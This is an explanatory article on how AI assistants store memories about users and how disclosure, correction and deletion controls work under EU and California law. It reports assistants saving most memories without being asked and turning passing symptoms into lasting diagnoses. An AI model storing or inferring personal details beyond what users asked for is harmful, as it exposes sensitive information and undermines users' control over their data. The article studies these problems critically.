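# Data-transparency controls for AI systems: showing people what is stored about them and letting them delete it

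## What an AI assistant stores about a person, and what these controls do

Data-transparency controls are the screens, settings and commands that let people see, correct and delete what a computer system stores about them. Google built early versions for search and viewing histories. Stored data is harder to manage in assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they keep conversations and also write their own notes about the user to draw on in later ones. Someone who wants to erase a fact may have to find it in both the messages they typed and the notes the assistant wrote.

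### One sentence and where it goes

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I have moved to Paris for a new job." The places described below are all ordinary parts of how assistants work, though few products will keep that sentence in every one.

The most obvious stored copy of a user's information is the message itself. Messages, files and voice recordings are source records, meaning the original items in which information entered the system. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. It then disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the account. ChatGPT may save an uploaded file, such as an employment contract, separately from the chat, in which case deleting the chat does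 not delete the file. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, saved chats expire after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

The assistant's reply can hold a second copy of what the user said. For example, "Congratulations on the job in Paris! Do you need help finding a flat?" repeats the fact that the user has a job in Paris and adds a guess that they may need a flat. Deleting the chat normally deletes the reply too, but a tool that searches only the user's messages would miss it.

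The assistant may also create saved memories, which are separate, individually listed facts such as "User moved to Paris for a new job." OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting the original chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it. The assistant can save memories without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories in ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that more than 95% were unrequested in histories from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that 99.4% of 12,112 memories were unrequested, though the donors may overlap with Zaman and Hoque's. Both academic teams looked for trigger words such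 as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed requests phrased in other ways, but probably too few to change the overall finding. These results seem inconsistent with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which still defines saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep.

A memory summary is a running description of the user that the assistant writes and updates from past chats and other sources. The sentence has no entry of its own there and might become half a line in a paragraph about work and travel. The system can also change that line later without new input from the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, gives the example of an upcoming trip to Singapore that the system later rewrites as a past one. "Has just moved to Paris" could become "lives in Paris" in the same way.

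A system may also keep a search index for finding old conversations, in which each text is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. When the user later asks about lunch near the office, the system converts that question too and looks for stored texts with similar numbers, so it can find the Paris message even though the message shares no words with the question. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists this method alongside keyword and graph search as a way of choosing which memories a model receives.

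The remaining copies serve the company more than the user. A safety log holds material the company keeps to detect and investigate misuse. A filter is unlikely to flag news of a job on its own, but it may flag the chat that contains it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for the text of flagged chats and seven years for their safety classifier scores. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity.

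A backup is a spare copy used to recover from failures. Google estimates in its general retention policy that it takes about two months to remove deleted data from its live systems and up to six months to remove it from its encrypted backups. A training set is the text a company uses to train later models. If the user has allowed it, Anthropic may keep chats there in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not change models that have already been trained.

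### Provided, observed and derived data

The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, issued its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* in 2016, before assistants of this kind existed. The guidelines explain which data people may take from one service to another. According to Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party guidance on GDPR*, they distinguish between data that a person knowingly provides, data that a service observes through use, and data that the service infers or derives. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, quotes activity logs and search histories as examples of observed data, and a profile for assigning a credit score as an example of inferred data.

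In the Paris case, the user provided the sentence. The service observed the time of the message, the type of phone and perhaps a network address in France. The saved memory, the memory summary and the embedding are derived data, which is anything the system produced from source records. Some derived data only restates what the person said. An inference is something the system concluded about the person that the person never stated, such as that the user speaks French or is looking for a flat.

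The software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its stored profile of him, which included information he had never typed. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces observed data from the profile, such as his device, the age of his account and his average message length. The profile also contained a judgement that he expects practical content underneath a playful tone, and a tally rating 25% of his recent messages as good interactions and 7% as bad. Willison saw only the model's output, not the underlying database, so the profile is evidence of the kinds of data in use, but ChatGPT may have stored other data too.

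In the donated histories, Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Dash and colleagues classed 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and 52% as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. These figures are rough because the researchers used a language model to label the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories 74% of the time. They also judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory can draw on a user's own words and still misrepresent them. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. For example, if a user mentions having headaches since a move, the memory could list a chronic condition.

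The notes also contain information about people who never used the product. Garimella found identifying details about someone other than the user in 5.8% of memories, from more than a quarter of the users. If our user had added that a partner would follow in June, the assistant could have stored a fact about the partner, who would have no screen where they could see it.

Companies do not always draw these distinctions where a reader would expect them. Google's notice separates information people provide from information Google collects as they use Gemini. It puts chat summaries and "personalized insights" in the second group, alongside crash reports and browser settings, although a summary of someone's life is a very different kind of record.

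### Why "the AI remembers" usually means stored text

A language model produces a reply from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its prompt, the text it receives with each request. When a user tells an assistant that they live in Paris, the software around the model saves a note, normally without changing the weights. If the user asks for a bakery a month later, the software adds the note to the prompt along with the question, so the model can recommend one in Paris.

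ChatGPT's original memory worked this way. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, published the instruction behind it. The model could send text to a tool called "bio", and the text would appear in its context in future conversations. For the broader 2025 feature, Willison relied on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, who concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into every new chat. OpenAI's account is vaguer but compatible. The company compares the feature to custom instructions, the standing guidance that users write for ChatGPT, and states that relevant information from old conversations "may be added to new ones."

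Published prompts from research systems show how stored facts reach the model. According to a prompt in *AUGUSTUS* (2025), the model's core memory, including key details about the user, is part of its initial instructions and always in view. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) includes a prompt that lists facts collected by the memory software Mem0, with an instruction to apply them "even if the current request doesn't cue them." An instruction like that would explain why many users have been surprised to find personal details they didn't ask for in a response. When Willison asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, the picture included an unrequested sign for Half Moon Bay, Willison's home town.

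Other designs fetch notes only when they seem useful. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers, gives the model a directory of files to consult when needed, so it doesn't have to load everything at the start. A note in a file affects only the conversations in which the model opens it, whereas a note that is always in the prompt can influence any answer.

If the software no longer has any text about Paris to place in the prompt, the model cannot use the fact, and it does not need to be retrained. But any remaining copy can bring the fact back into the prompt. If a user deletes the saved memory but keeps the old chat, the assistant may still use the fact through the chat history, which is why OpenAI advises deleting both.

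Some systems store memories as numbers rather than text. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which does this by altering a matrix while the model's trained weights stay fixed. No line of text in it corresponds to Paris, and correcting that fact would require evidence of which changes to the matrix produced it.

### Disclose, correct, delete

One of a transparency control's three jobs is disclosure, which means showing people what the system holds, including derived data. For the Paris user, that means the old chat, the saved memory and the line in the summary, ideally with some indication of which came from which.

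A correction control lets people replace stored information that is wrong or out of date. Suppose the job in Paris falls through and the user moves to Lyon instead. The stored note will now keep causing bad answers, from restaurant tips to tax advice. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, an edit to one memory topic in Claude applies to every later conversation. The original message still mentions Paris, however, so a system that rebuilds its summary from old chats could reintroduce the error unless the correction takes precedence.

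Deleting information means removing it so that the system can no longer retrieve or use it. Suppression is a weaker measure in which the system stops using or mentioning something but still stores it, though the two can look the same to the user. For example, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes references to a topic rarer but doesn't delete their source. What a delete button removes can also differ between versions of the same product. In Claude's older memory, deleting a conversation removed it from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the current version, memories made from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them too.

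### From Google Dashboard to editable memory

Google launched its Dashboard in 2009 as one page showing which of its products a person used and some of the data in each. *Improving our privacy controls with a new Google Dashboard* (Fair, 2017) describes later additions, including a tool for downloading one's data, launched in 2011, and the My Activity page, launched in 2016. My Activity showed searches, YouTube views and other events as a series of cards, and people could delete everything from a date range or on a topic (TNW, *Google’s new My Activity page lets you see all your Google history*, 2016). By September 2017, more than 150 million people had used My Activity. Fair mentions finding a funny video again as one of its uses, so this number doesn't measure how many people came to inspect or delete their records.

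A card in My Activity stood for something the person had done, whereas the controls OpenAI began testing in February 2024 listed memories that ChatGPT had written as sentences. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI promised that users could view and delete single memories, clear them all or switch the feature off. By September 2024, ChatGPT also displayed a notice whenever it updated a memory. In April 2025, it began to draw on all past chats. Willison, who had been content with a list of notes he could browse and prune, objected that the new feature took this control away.

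Editable pages then spread. In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude's users would be able to view and edit its memory from the settings menu, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar page for facts that people ask Gemini to keep. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their designs in opposite directions. OpenAI moved from a list of separate memories towards a continually updated summary, which users can correct but which OpenAI says leaves things out. Anthropic replaced its summary with short files, one per topic, for most users, and *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the list of these files includes everything Claude remembers.

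Users can't easily check such an assurance, and a builder can get it wrong in good faith. Three questions therefore recur throughout the subject. Is the list of stored data complete, and can an ordinary person read it? Does deletion work, and can it do so without ruining the product for users? Do users develop warranted trust, which rises and falls with how the system actually behaves, or does a tidy settings page reassure them regardless of what the system does?

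## What the law requires of disclosure and deletion

The EU's GDPR and two California privacy statutes set most of the legal minimum for these controls. Lawmakers had customer databases in mind, but they defined personal data broadly enough to cover a chat, a saved memory or a line in a memory summary.

### Access, erasure and defaults in the EU

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the GDPR, lets people ask any organisation whether it is processing data about them and obtain a copy. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it will keep it (or how it decides that) and where it came from, if not from the person. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whoever supplied it, and European regulators' guidelines on access expressly include inferences. The right to data portability, described earlier,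 does not cover inferences, so a company that answers an access request with its portability export could omit the notes its assistant wrote about the person.

Article 12 governs how the company must answer. The reply has to be concise, easy to access, in plain language and normally free. The company has one month to reply, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

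Article 17 contains the right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten, and it has conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis.
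- The person successfully objects to the processing.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

If the Paris user has moved to Lyon, for example, they could argue that the company no longer needs the old note. Someone who presses a delete button doesn't have to show a ground, because companies offer the button to everyone. The grounds matter for data the button doesn't delete, such as a flagged chat in a safety log.

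Even then, a company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. These exceptions do not include improving a product. How the right applies to a model already trained on the data is less settled.

Article 25 covers default settings, which most people never change. By default, a company may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores it and who can see it. The article doesn't specify whether an assistant's memory should start switched on. A company could argue that it needs to remember a user's job to personalise answers, but it would have more trouble justifying the records Zaman and Hoque found, which listed passing symptoms as lasting traits.

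### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A year later, none of these changes had become law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

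The Council of the EU's draft of June 2026, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, leaves Articles 15 and 17 alone but changes when a company can refuse a request. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. That could affect people who need their data for another dispute, such as the Uber drivers mentioned in Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data-protection bodies replied that the test should be abusive intention. The Council's draft adopts that test and, as worded, would apply it to erasure requests as well as access requests.

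Another amendment could affect erasure indirectly. The campaign group noyb, which strongly opposes the Council's October text, argues in *AI* that the text would presume companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI, so they would not need consent. Users would then have no consent to withdraw and would have to object to the processing instead. White describes the same provisions as clarifications with safeguards.

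### California's access and deletion rights

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to know what larger businesses have collected about them and to have data deleted. A business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it notifies the person.

California's right to know covers information collected *about* a person, which the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 includes inferences the business generates itself, while the right to delete covers information collected *from* the person. On a literal reading, the Paris user could see an inference that they speak French but could not make the company delete it. California's exceptions are also broader than Europe's. For example, a business may keep data for internal uses the customer would reasonably expect.

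The second statute, the Delete Act, covers data brokers, companies that people may never have heard of. It created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), run by the state regulator CalPrivacy. A person can use DROP to send one deletion request to more than 600 brokers, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains. The platform converts the person's details into hashes, scrambled codes that brokers can compare with their own records without receiving the original details. A broker may not find the person if it has no matching detail on file.

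Brokers had to start processing deletion requests on 1 August 2026. According to Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025), they must collect new requests at least every 45 days and maintain suppression lists. These lists stop a broker from selling data about the same person if it acquires more later, so the broker has to keep a small record of the person to honour the deletion. Users can check the status of their request with each broker, though updates can take up to 90 days, according to CalPrivacy's *Check DROP status*.

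CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirmed in October that the platform was running and brokers were processing requests. More than 450,000 people had submitted requests by about August, according to agency figures in Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A broker that fails to process requests faces a fine of $200 per day for each consumer. But compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, so the status page currently depends largely on brokers' own reports.

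CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* quotes the legal definition of a broker, which covers only businesses that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. An AI assistant's users have a direct relationship with its maker, so DROP doesn't delete anyone's ChatGPT history. A builder could still show a separate status for each recipient, as DROP does, because users can't tell from a chat's disappearance from the screen what happened to the other copies.

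### What regulators found in practice

In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, using a questionnaire that 764 organisations answered. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) identified seven recurring problems, and an AI company could easily have several of them.

Seventeen authorities raised concerns about missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures for handling requests. Some organisations couldn't locate all the data a request covered, and one assumed that emails weren't included. Others treated closing an account as erasure, so a person could delete their profile or app while the organisation kept the data in its internal systems.

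Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. Many organisations waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, and regulators have not yet said how long an organisation can wait and still erase data "without undue delay". The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, because backups are meant to preserve data intact in case of an attack. It expects an organisation that leaves a backup unedited for this reason to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup.

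Organisations also commonly anonymised data instead of deleting it. Some did this badly, masking part of a record or replacing a name with a code, which can leave the person identifiable. An AI assistant's maker would face the same problem with chats, because a user who mentions their employer and street can often still be identified after the account name is removed.

These findings can't show how well the large AI companies perform. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and much of the evidence was respondents' own descriptions of their procedures. Organisations with weak procedures also had a reason not to reply.

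The penalties in the report are small compared with the legal maximum for violating these rights, which is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch authority fined a company 6,000 euros for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish parking firm was ultimately fined 70,000 euros for offences that included failing to delete data.

### When a company keeps what a user deleted

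Courts can require a company to keep data that it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

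The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers using OpenAI's models. It also covered temporary chats, which users had chosen because OpenAI would not keep them for long. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were developers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store the logs. A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's screen, but OpenAI kept its contents in a separate store, which it said only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI published an explanation for users on 5 June, about three weeks after the order.

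District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection later that month. The parties agreed to end the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI returned to its usual policy of deletion within 30 days. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, which went back to April, so chats that users had deleted in June remained stored after the order ended. It also had to continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

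The order also complicated OpenAI's compliance with EU law. Article 17 lets a company keep data to comply with a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law. A US court order doesn't qualify, so OpenAI would probably have needed to rely on the exception for legal claims.

In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Amazon of breaking its promises about deleting Alexa data. Amazon had told parents that they could delete their children's voice recordings. According to the FTC's complaint, when parents did so, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the written transcripts, a form of derived data, in at least some of its databases. The complaint also accused Amazon of keeping location data that users had asked it to delete.

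Amazon denied breaking the law but settled for $25 million, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement also barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products. Part of the case rested on the general US ban on deceptive business practices, so a company with no legal duty to offer a delete button can still face legal action if it offers one that doesn't work as described.

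### What the duties mean for the interface

None of these laws prescribes a particular screen. The right-hand column below is a practical reading of what a builder would need to provide.

| Duty | Legal basis | Requirement on the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Give people a copy of their data | GDPR Article 15; CCPA right to know | Include memories, summaries and inferences in the list or download, as well as chats |
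| Explain the processing | GDPR Article 15 | State the purpose, recipients and retention period for each kind of data |
| Communicate clearly | GDPR Article 12 | Use everyday words and make the page easy to find |
| Respond on time | One month under the GDPR; 45 days under the CCPA | Confirm each request, give a due date and report any extension |
| Erase data on valid request | GDPR Article 17; CCPA right to delete | Let people delete derived data too, and distinguish this from closing an account |
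| Justify a refusal | GDPR Article 12 | Name what the company is keeping, give the reason and explain how to complain |
| Limit data by default | GDPR Article 25 | Preset the least collection and shortest storage that the feature needs |
| Keep deletion promises | US ban on deceptive practices | Disclose which copies remain, and update the wording if a court order suspends deletion |

A company could meet most of these requirements with a web form and a file emailed a month later. The law doesn't require a live list of memories, a delete button beside each one or a link from a memory to the chat it came from. It also doesn't specify whether deleting a chat should delete the memories made from it, and the old and new versions of Claude's memory handle this differently. Designers can decide all of this, as long as they don't manipulate people out of deleting.

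## Listing the stored data so that people can read it

A company can answer an access request with a complete file that hardly anyone can use. To make stored data readable, a builder has to decide what to say about each item and how to arrange them so that people can find the ones they care about.

### What each entry should contain

"User moved to Paris for a new job" tells the user what the assistant has stored, but not how it knows this, who can use it or how long it will last. A full entry has seven parts. This one is for the Paris user, with invented dates and chat titles:

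| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | You moved to Paris for a new job. |
| Stated or inferred | You told the assistant this. |
| Source | Your message of 3 March 2026 in the chat "Packing list" (link) |
| Date | Saved on 3 March 2026; no changes since |
| Use | Helps with questions about places, travel and work. Last use: 28 November 2026, in "Bakery near the office". Advertisers and other apps have no access. |
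| Retention period | Until you delete it, then up to 30 days in logs |
| Actions | Correct, stop using, delete, or show two items that came from this one |

The "stated or inferred" label matters most when the assistant has guessed. Suppose it also stores "Speaks French". Without a label, the user may assume they said so. A label such as "The assistant guessed this from your move to Paris" shows how weak the evidence is. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe how a system first extracts facts from messages, then draws conclusions from them. They argue that people should be able to trace both steps. Here, the guess about French would link to the fact about Paris, which would link to the original message.

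Linking to the source also lets people check whether the system understood the source. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, sets the goal that every answer should point to a stored record that supports it. If there is no such record, the assistant has to say so "rather than produce a plausible sentence". The same rule would suit a list of memories, where an entry should give its source as unknown if the system can't trace it.

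Each entry should show when it was last changed as well as when it was created, because some assistants rewrite their own notes. *Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026) compared the functions of 15 AI memory systems and found that few supported tracking changes. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories, but only on some plans and platforms.

"Personalisation" is too vague a description of how data is used, because people also care who benefits. The 18 ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with different uses of inferences about them. Their average rating was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used them to improve its conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them to target ads and 2.34 when outside tools used them to act on the user's behalf.

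The retention period needs two figures, one for before the user presses delete and one for after. Some items could also have an expiry date. "Looking for a flat in Paris", for example, will probably be wrong within months. Several people in the same study objected to an assistant indefinitely keeping details that had been useful only for one task.

### How people react to seeing inferences

A company might leave inferences off the list for fear of unsettling people. To test reactions, Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, draws inferences from it and links each one to the messages behind it. Participants explored the results for about 15 minutes. Each then rated twelve inferences, six they had picked and six the tool had scored as especially sensitive, except for one person who had only eleven to rate. In total, they rated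 215.

Average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported much more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. When the system suggested that she might be socially isolated, one participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier conversations.

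This is a reason to show evidence beside an inference, and participants used the linked messages to decide what to correct or restrict. However, everyone had those links, so we can't tell from the study how much they reduced discomfort.

Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate. Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. A further 15 were accurate but still uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity, and others that exposed unpublished research. A "correct this" button would help with the job description error but not with the exposed research, because those inferences were accurate.

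Accuracy is a poor predictor of whether people will accept an AI's inferences about them. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports a weak correlation (0.263) between how accurate people found the inferences and how comfortable they were with them. When people disliked an accurate inference, they often said the information was sensitive or private.

Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly young, lived in the US and knew AI well. They also looked at inferences that a research tool had made, which may differ from those ChatGPT makes. People might react more strongly if they found the same statements in a company's working profile of them.

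### Forms of display

Many of the systems that Kim and colleagues surveyed had only a programming interface, which is no use to an ordinary person. Those with a visual interface mostly showed memories as a list, a table or a chat log, often with a side panel for details. One exception was Memolet, a research system that lays out past conversations as cards on a canvas.

The researchers suggest that designers' metaphors limit what they build. They identify three common ones: memory as a database, as human cognition and as a set of skills or tools. A designer who thinks of human memory, for example, may overlook the fact that an AI system can keep things without ever forgetting. They propose seven alternatives:

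- software version control
- the Zettelkasten, a box of linked index cards
- requirements documents
- the personal diary
- the community archive
- cultural probes, which are ambiguous prompts for generating ideas
- science fiction

Some of these analogies are of little use in designing a settings page, but a page modeled on version control could show who changed a memory, when and why. As with a diary, people may have written candidly because they expected no other readers. These ideas are starting points for design, and the researchers did not test them with users.

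Consumer assistants use six main forms of display, often several at once.

A chronological activity log shows what a person did. In Gemini Apps activity, Google lists past chats and adds icons to those containing audio, a shared screen or camera video. The user can open these media under "Details". People can check such a log against their memory, so it is good for finding a particular message. The Paris user would find the sentence they typed in a log of chats, but not what the assistant concluded from it.

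A list of saved memories gives each fact its own line, so the user can find and fix one mistake without changing anything else. But the list also has to include what the assistant decided to save. In October 2026, Oberoi reported in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* on an unfinished Gemini page called "Remembered items", for text and images that users had explicitly asked it to keep. Such a page helps users find their own notes, but it would be a poor account of what an assistant has stored. In the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues examined, a list of only the memories users had requested would have left out 96% of the saved memories.

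A prose summary is faster to read and shows how separate facts combine into a picture of someone, but it loses detail and can blur the line between what the user said and what the assistant inferred. Deltarune raised these problems on OpenAI's forum in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, after ChatGPT switched to summaries. Other users joined in, and one post in the thread called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard". In its example, a summary might reduce detailed records about stock, prices and certification to the fact that the user works in jewellery. An OpenAI employee replied that the company did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. The complaints show that a summary is hard to audit, but they came from people who relied on memory for complex work, so they don't show what most users prefer.

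Sources listed under an answer show people which stored data affected it. If ChatGPT recommends a bakery in Paris, for example, they can follow a link to the saved memory to see why. They see this when it matters, without looking for a settings page. But they see only the items involved in that answer, so they can't review everything stored about them this way. Software can record which items it gave the model, but it is much harder to establish how much each one influenced the answer.

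Asking the assistant what it remembers requires no menus and works by voice. It suits narrow questions, such as "Do you know where I live?" But a language model composes the answer and may leave things out or make them up. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found this method inconsistent in Gemini and warned that it doesn't always reveal how much the assistant has stored. A builder could make it more reliable by having ordinary software fetch the matching entries and show them word for word.

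A downloadable file can hold far more than a screen, and people can search it, keep it or give it to someone else to analyse. The people who donated their data to Dash and colleagues obtained such files through GDPR access requests. The files included ChatGPT's memories, but to find them the researchers had to search for messages from its "bio" tool that contained the phrase "model set context updated". They traced each one back to the user's message that had triggered it. Someone who opened the file to see what ChatGPT remembered would have had little chance of doing the same.

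### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show

ChatGPT's memory page, under Settings and Personalization, may show a memory summary, a list of saved memories or both, depending on the user's plan and version. Users can type a correction or highlight the part of the summary that is wrong. Some can also switch back to the older list, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

OpenAI says details missing from the summary may be less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The company doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive inferences count as unsuitable, the summary could omit the items a user would most want to check.

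ChatGPT also shows Sources under some answers. These can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email from a connected account. Users can open a source or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". These warnings stop people from mistaking either display for a full inventory, but users who check both still can't tell whether they have seen everything.

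Gemini's Memory summary, which began rolling out in November 2026, is a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations (Davies, 2026, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*). It sorts details into categories (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*). It is officially available to US adults with a paid Google AI plan (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*), although *Android Authority* also got it to work in a browser on a free account abroad.

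Gemini generates the summary when the user opens the page. Ellis found that the summary covered topics such as home, health and interests, and drew on connected apps as well as chats. It was available only in English. When Ellis mentioned having two cats in an Afrikaans conversation, the summary listed this in English. A translated entry is harder to check against the original words, and someone who doesn't read English can't check it.

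Google presents the Memory summary as one place to review and change what Gemini remembers. Its privacy notice directs people to other pages for their chats, connected apps, public links and information they have asked Gemini to save. The notice also lists data that a description of someone's life would probably leave out, such as device identifiers and interaction logs. The Paris user might find the move in the summary, but would need the notice to learn that Google also collects their general location.

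Anthropic introduced Claude's topic files in August 2026, and users can open, edit or delete each one. They are easier to inspect than a summary that the assistant keeps rewriting. But a topic can contain several facts, and Anthropic's help page doesn't mention labels that separate what the user said from what Claude inferred.

Anthropic's promise that the list contains everything Claude remembers also depends on a narrow meaning of "remembers". On paid plans, Claude can search old chats as well as read its memory files, so a fact could be missing from the listed topics but still available to Claude. When Claude uses a past chat, its answer includes a link to that chat. Anthropic also includes memory in data exports. On Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's export includes incognito chats, so an employer can see chats that don't appear in the employee's own history.

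### Reaching people who don't know memory exists

All these pages help only people who know there is something to look for. For *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people in China, 39 of whom had used ChatGPT. They report that 28 were completely unaware that memory was in use, and 30 had not noticed when the system added to it. Only five understood how long-term memory worked. Some participants thought it was limited to a single conversation, while others thought the system could share it with other users.

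The figure of 28 is uncertain, because the paper's next sentence describes the same number of people as *aware* of memory. The other results still suggest that confusion was widespread. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 22.6, so older or less experienced users might have known even less. Companies have promoted their assistants' memory features heavily since the study, so awareness may have improved.

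People may also overlook sensitive entries when every entry looks alike. Zhang and colleagues found that no participant had noticed private information in their stored memories without prompting, and attribute this partly to a plain list that did not emphasize sensitive items.

People have good reason to check what is stored about them. Dash and colleagues found memories in 65 of 80 donated ChatGPT histories, and 91% of the people with memories had at least one that contained personal data. More than half had information from the GDPR's specially protected categories, and 35% had something about their health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The donors were paid volunteers, mostly men, with at least 100 conversations each, so a casual user would probably have fewer such memories.

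An assistant can show people a memory when it saves one, so they don't have to visit a settings page to see it. ChatGPT's update notices do this, and Claude shows a notice above the message box whenever it saves something on a sensitive topic, for users who have allowed it to do so. People are more likely to keep reading the notices if they are reserved for sensitive items. Going by Dash and colleagues' counts, ChatGPT saved roughly one memory for every eleven user messages in the conversations where it saved anything, and many people would soon stop reading notices that frequent.

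Zhang and colleagues tried a more forceful approach with MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that opens after each exchange. It highlights private information that a model could infer from the user's messages and memories. Red marks very sensitive information and blue marks less sensitive information, while the strength of the colour shows the tool's confidence. Clicking an item shows the earlier messages and the words that led to the inference.

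In a five-day test, 36 people preferred MemoAnalyzer to ChatGPT's standard controls and to manual editing, and it did not noticeably slow them down. The test was too short to show whether people would tolerate months of pop-ups after every exchange. Companies also have a commercial reason to make memory visible. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which people rated a chatbot more favourably when they could see its memory, and less favourably when it had memory they couldn't see.

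### Making the list both complete and readable

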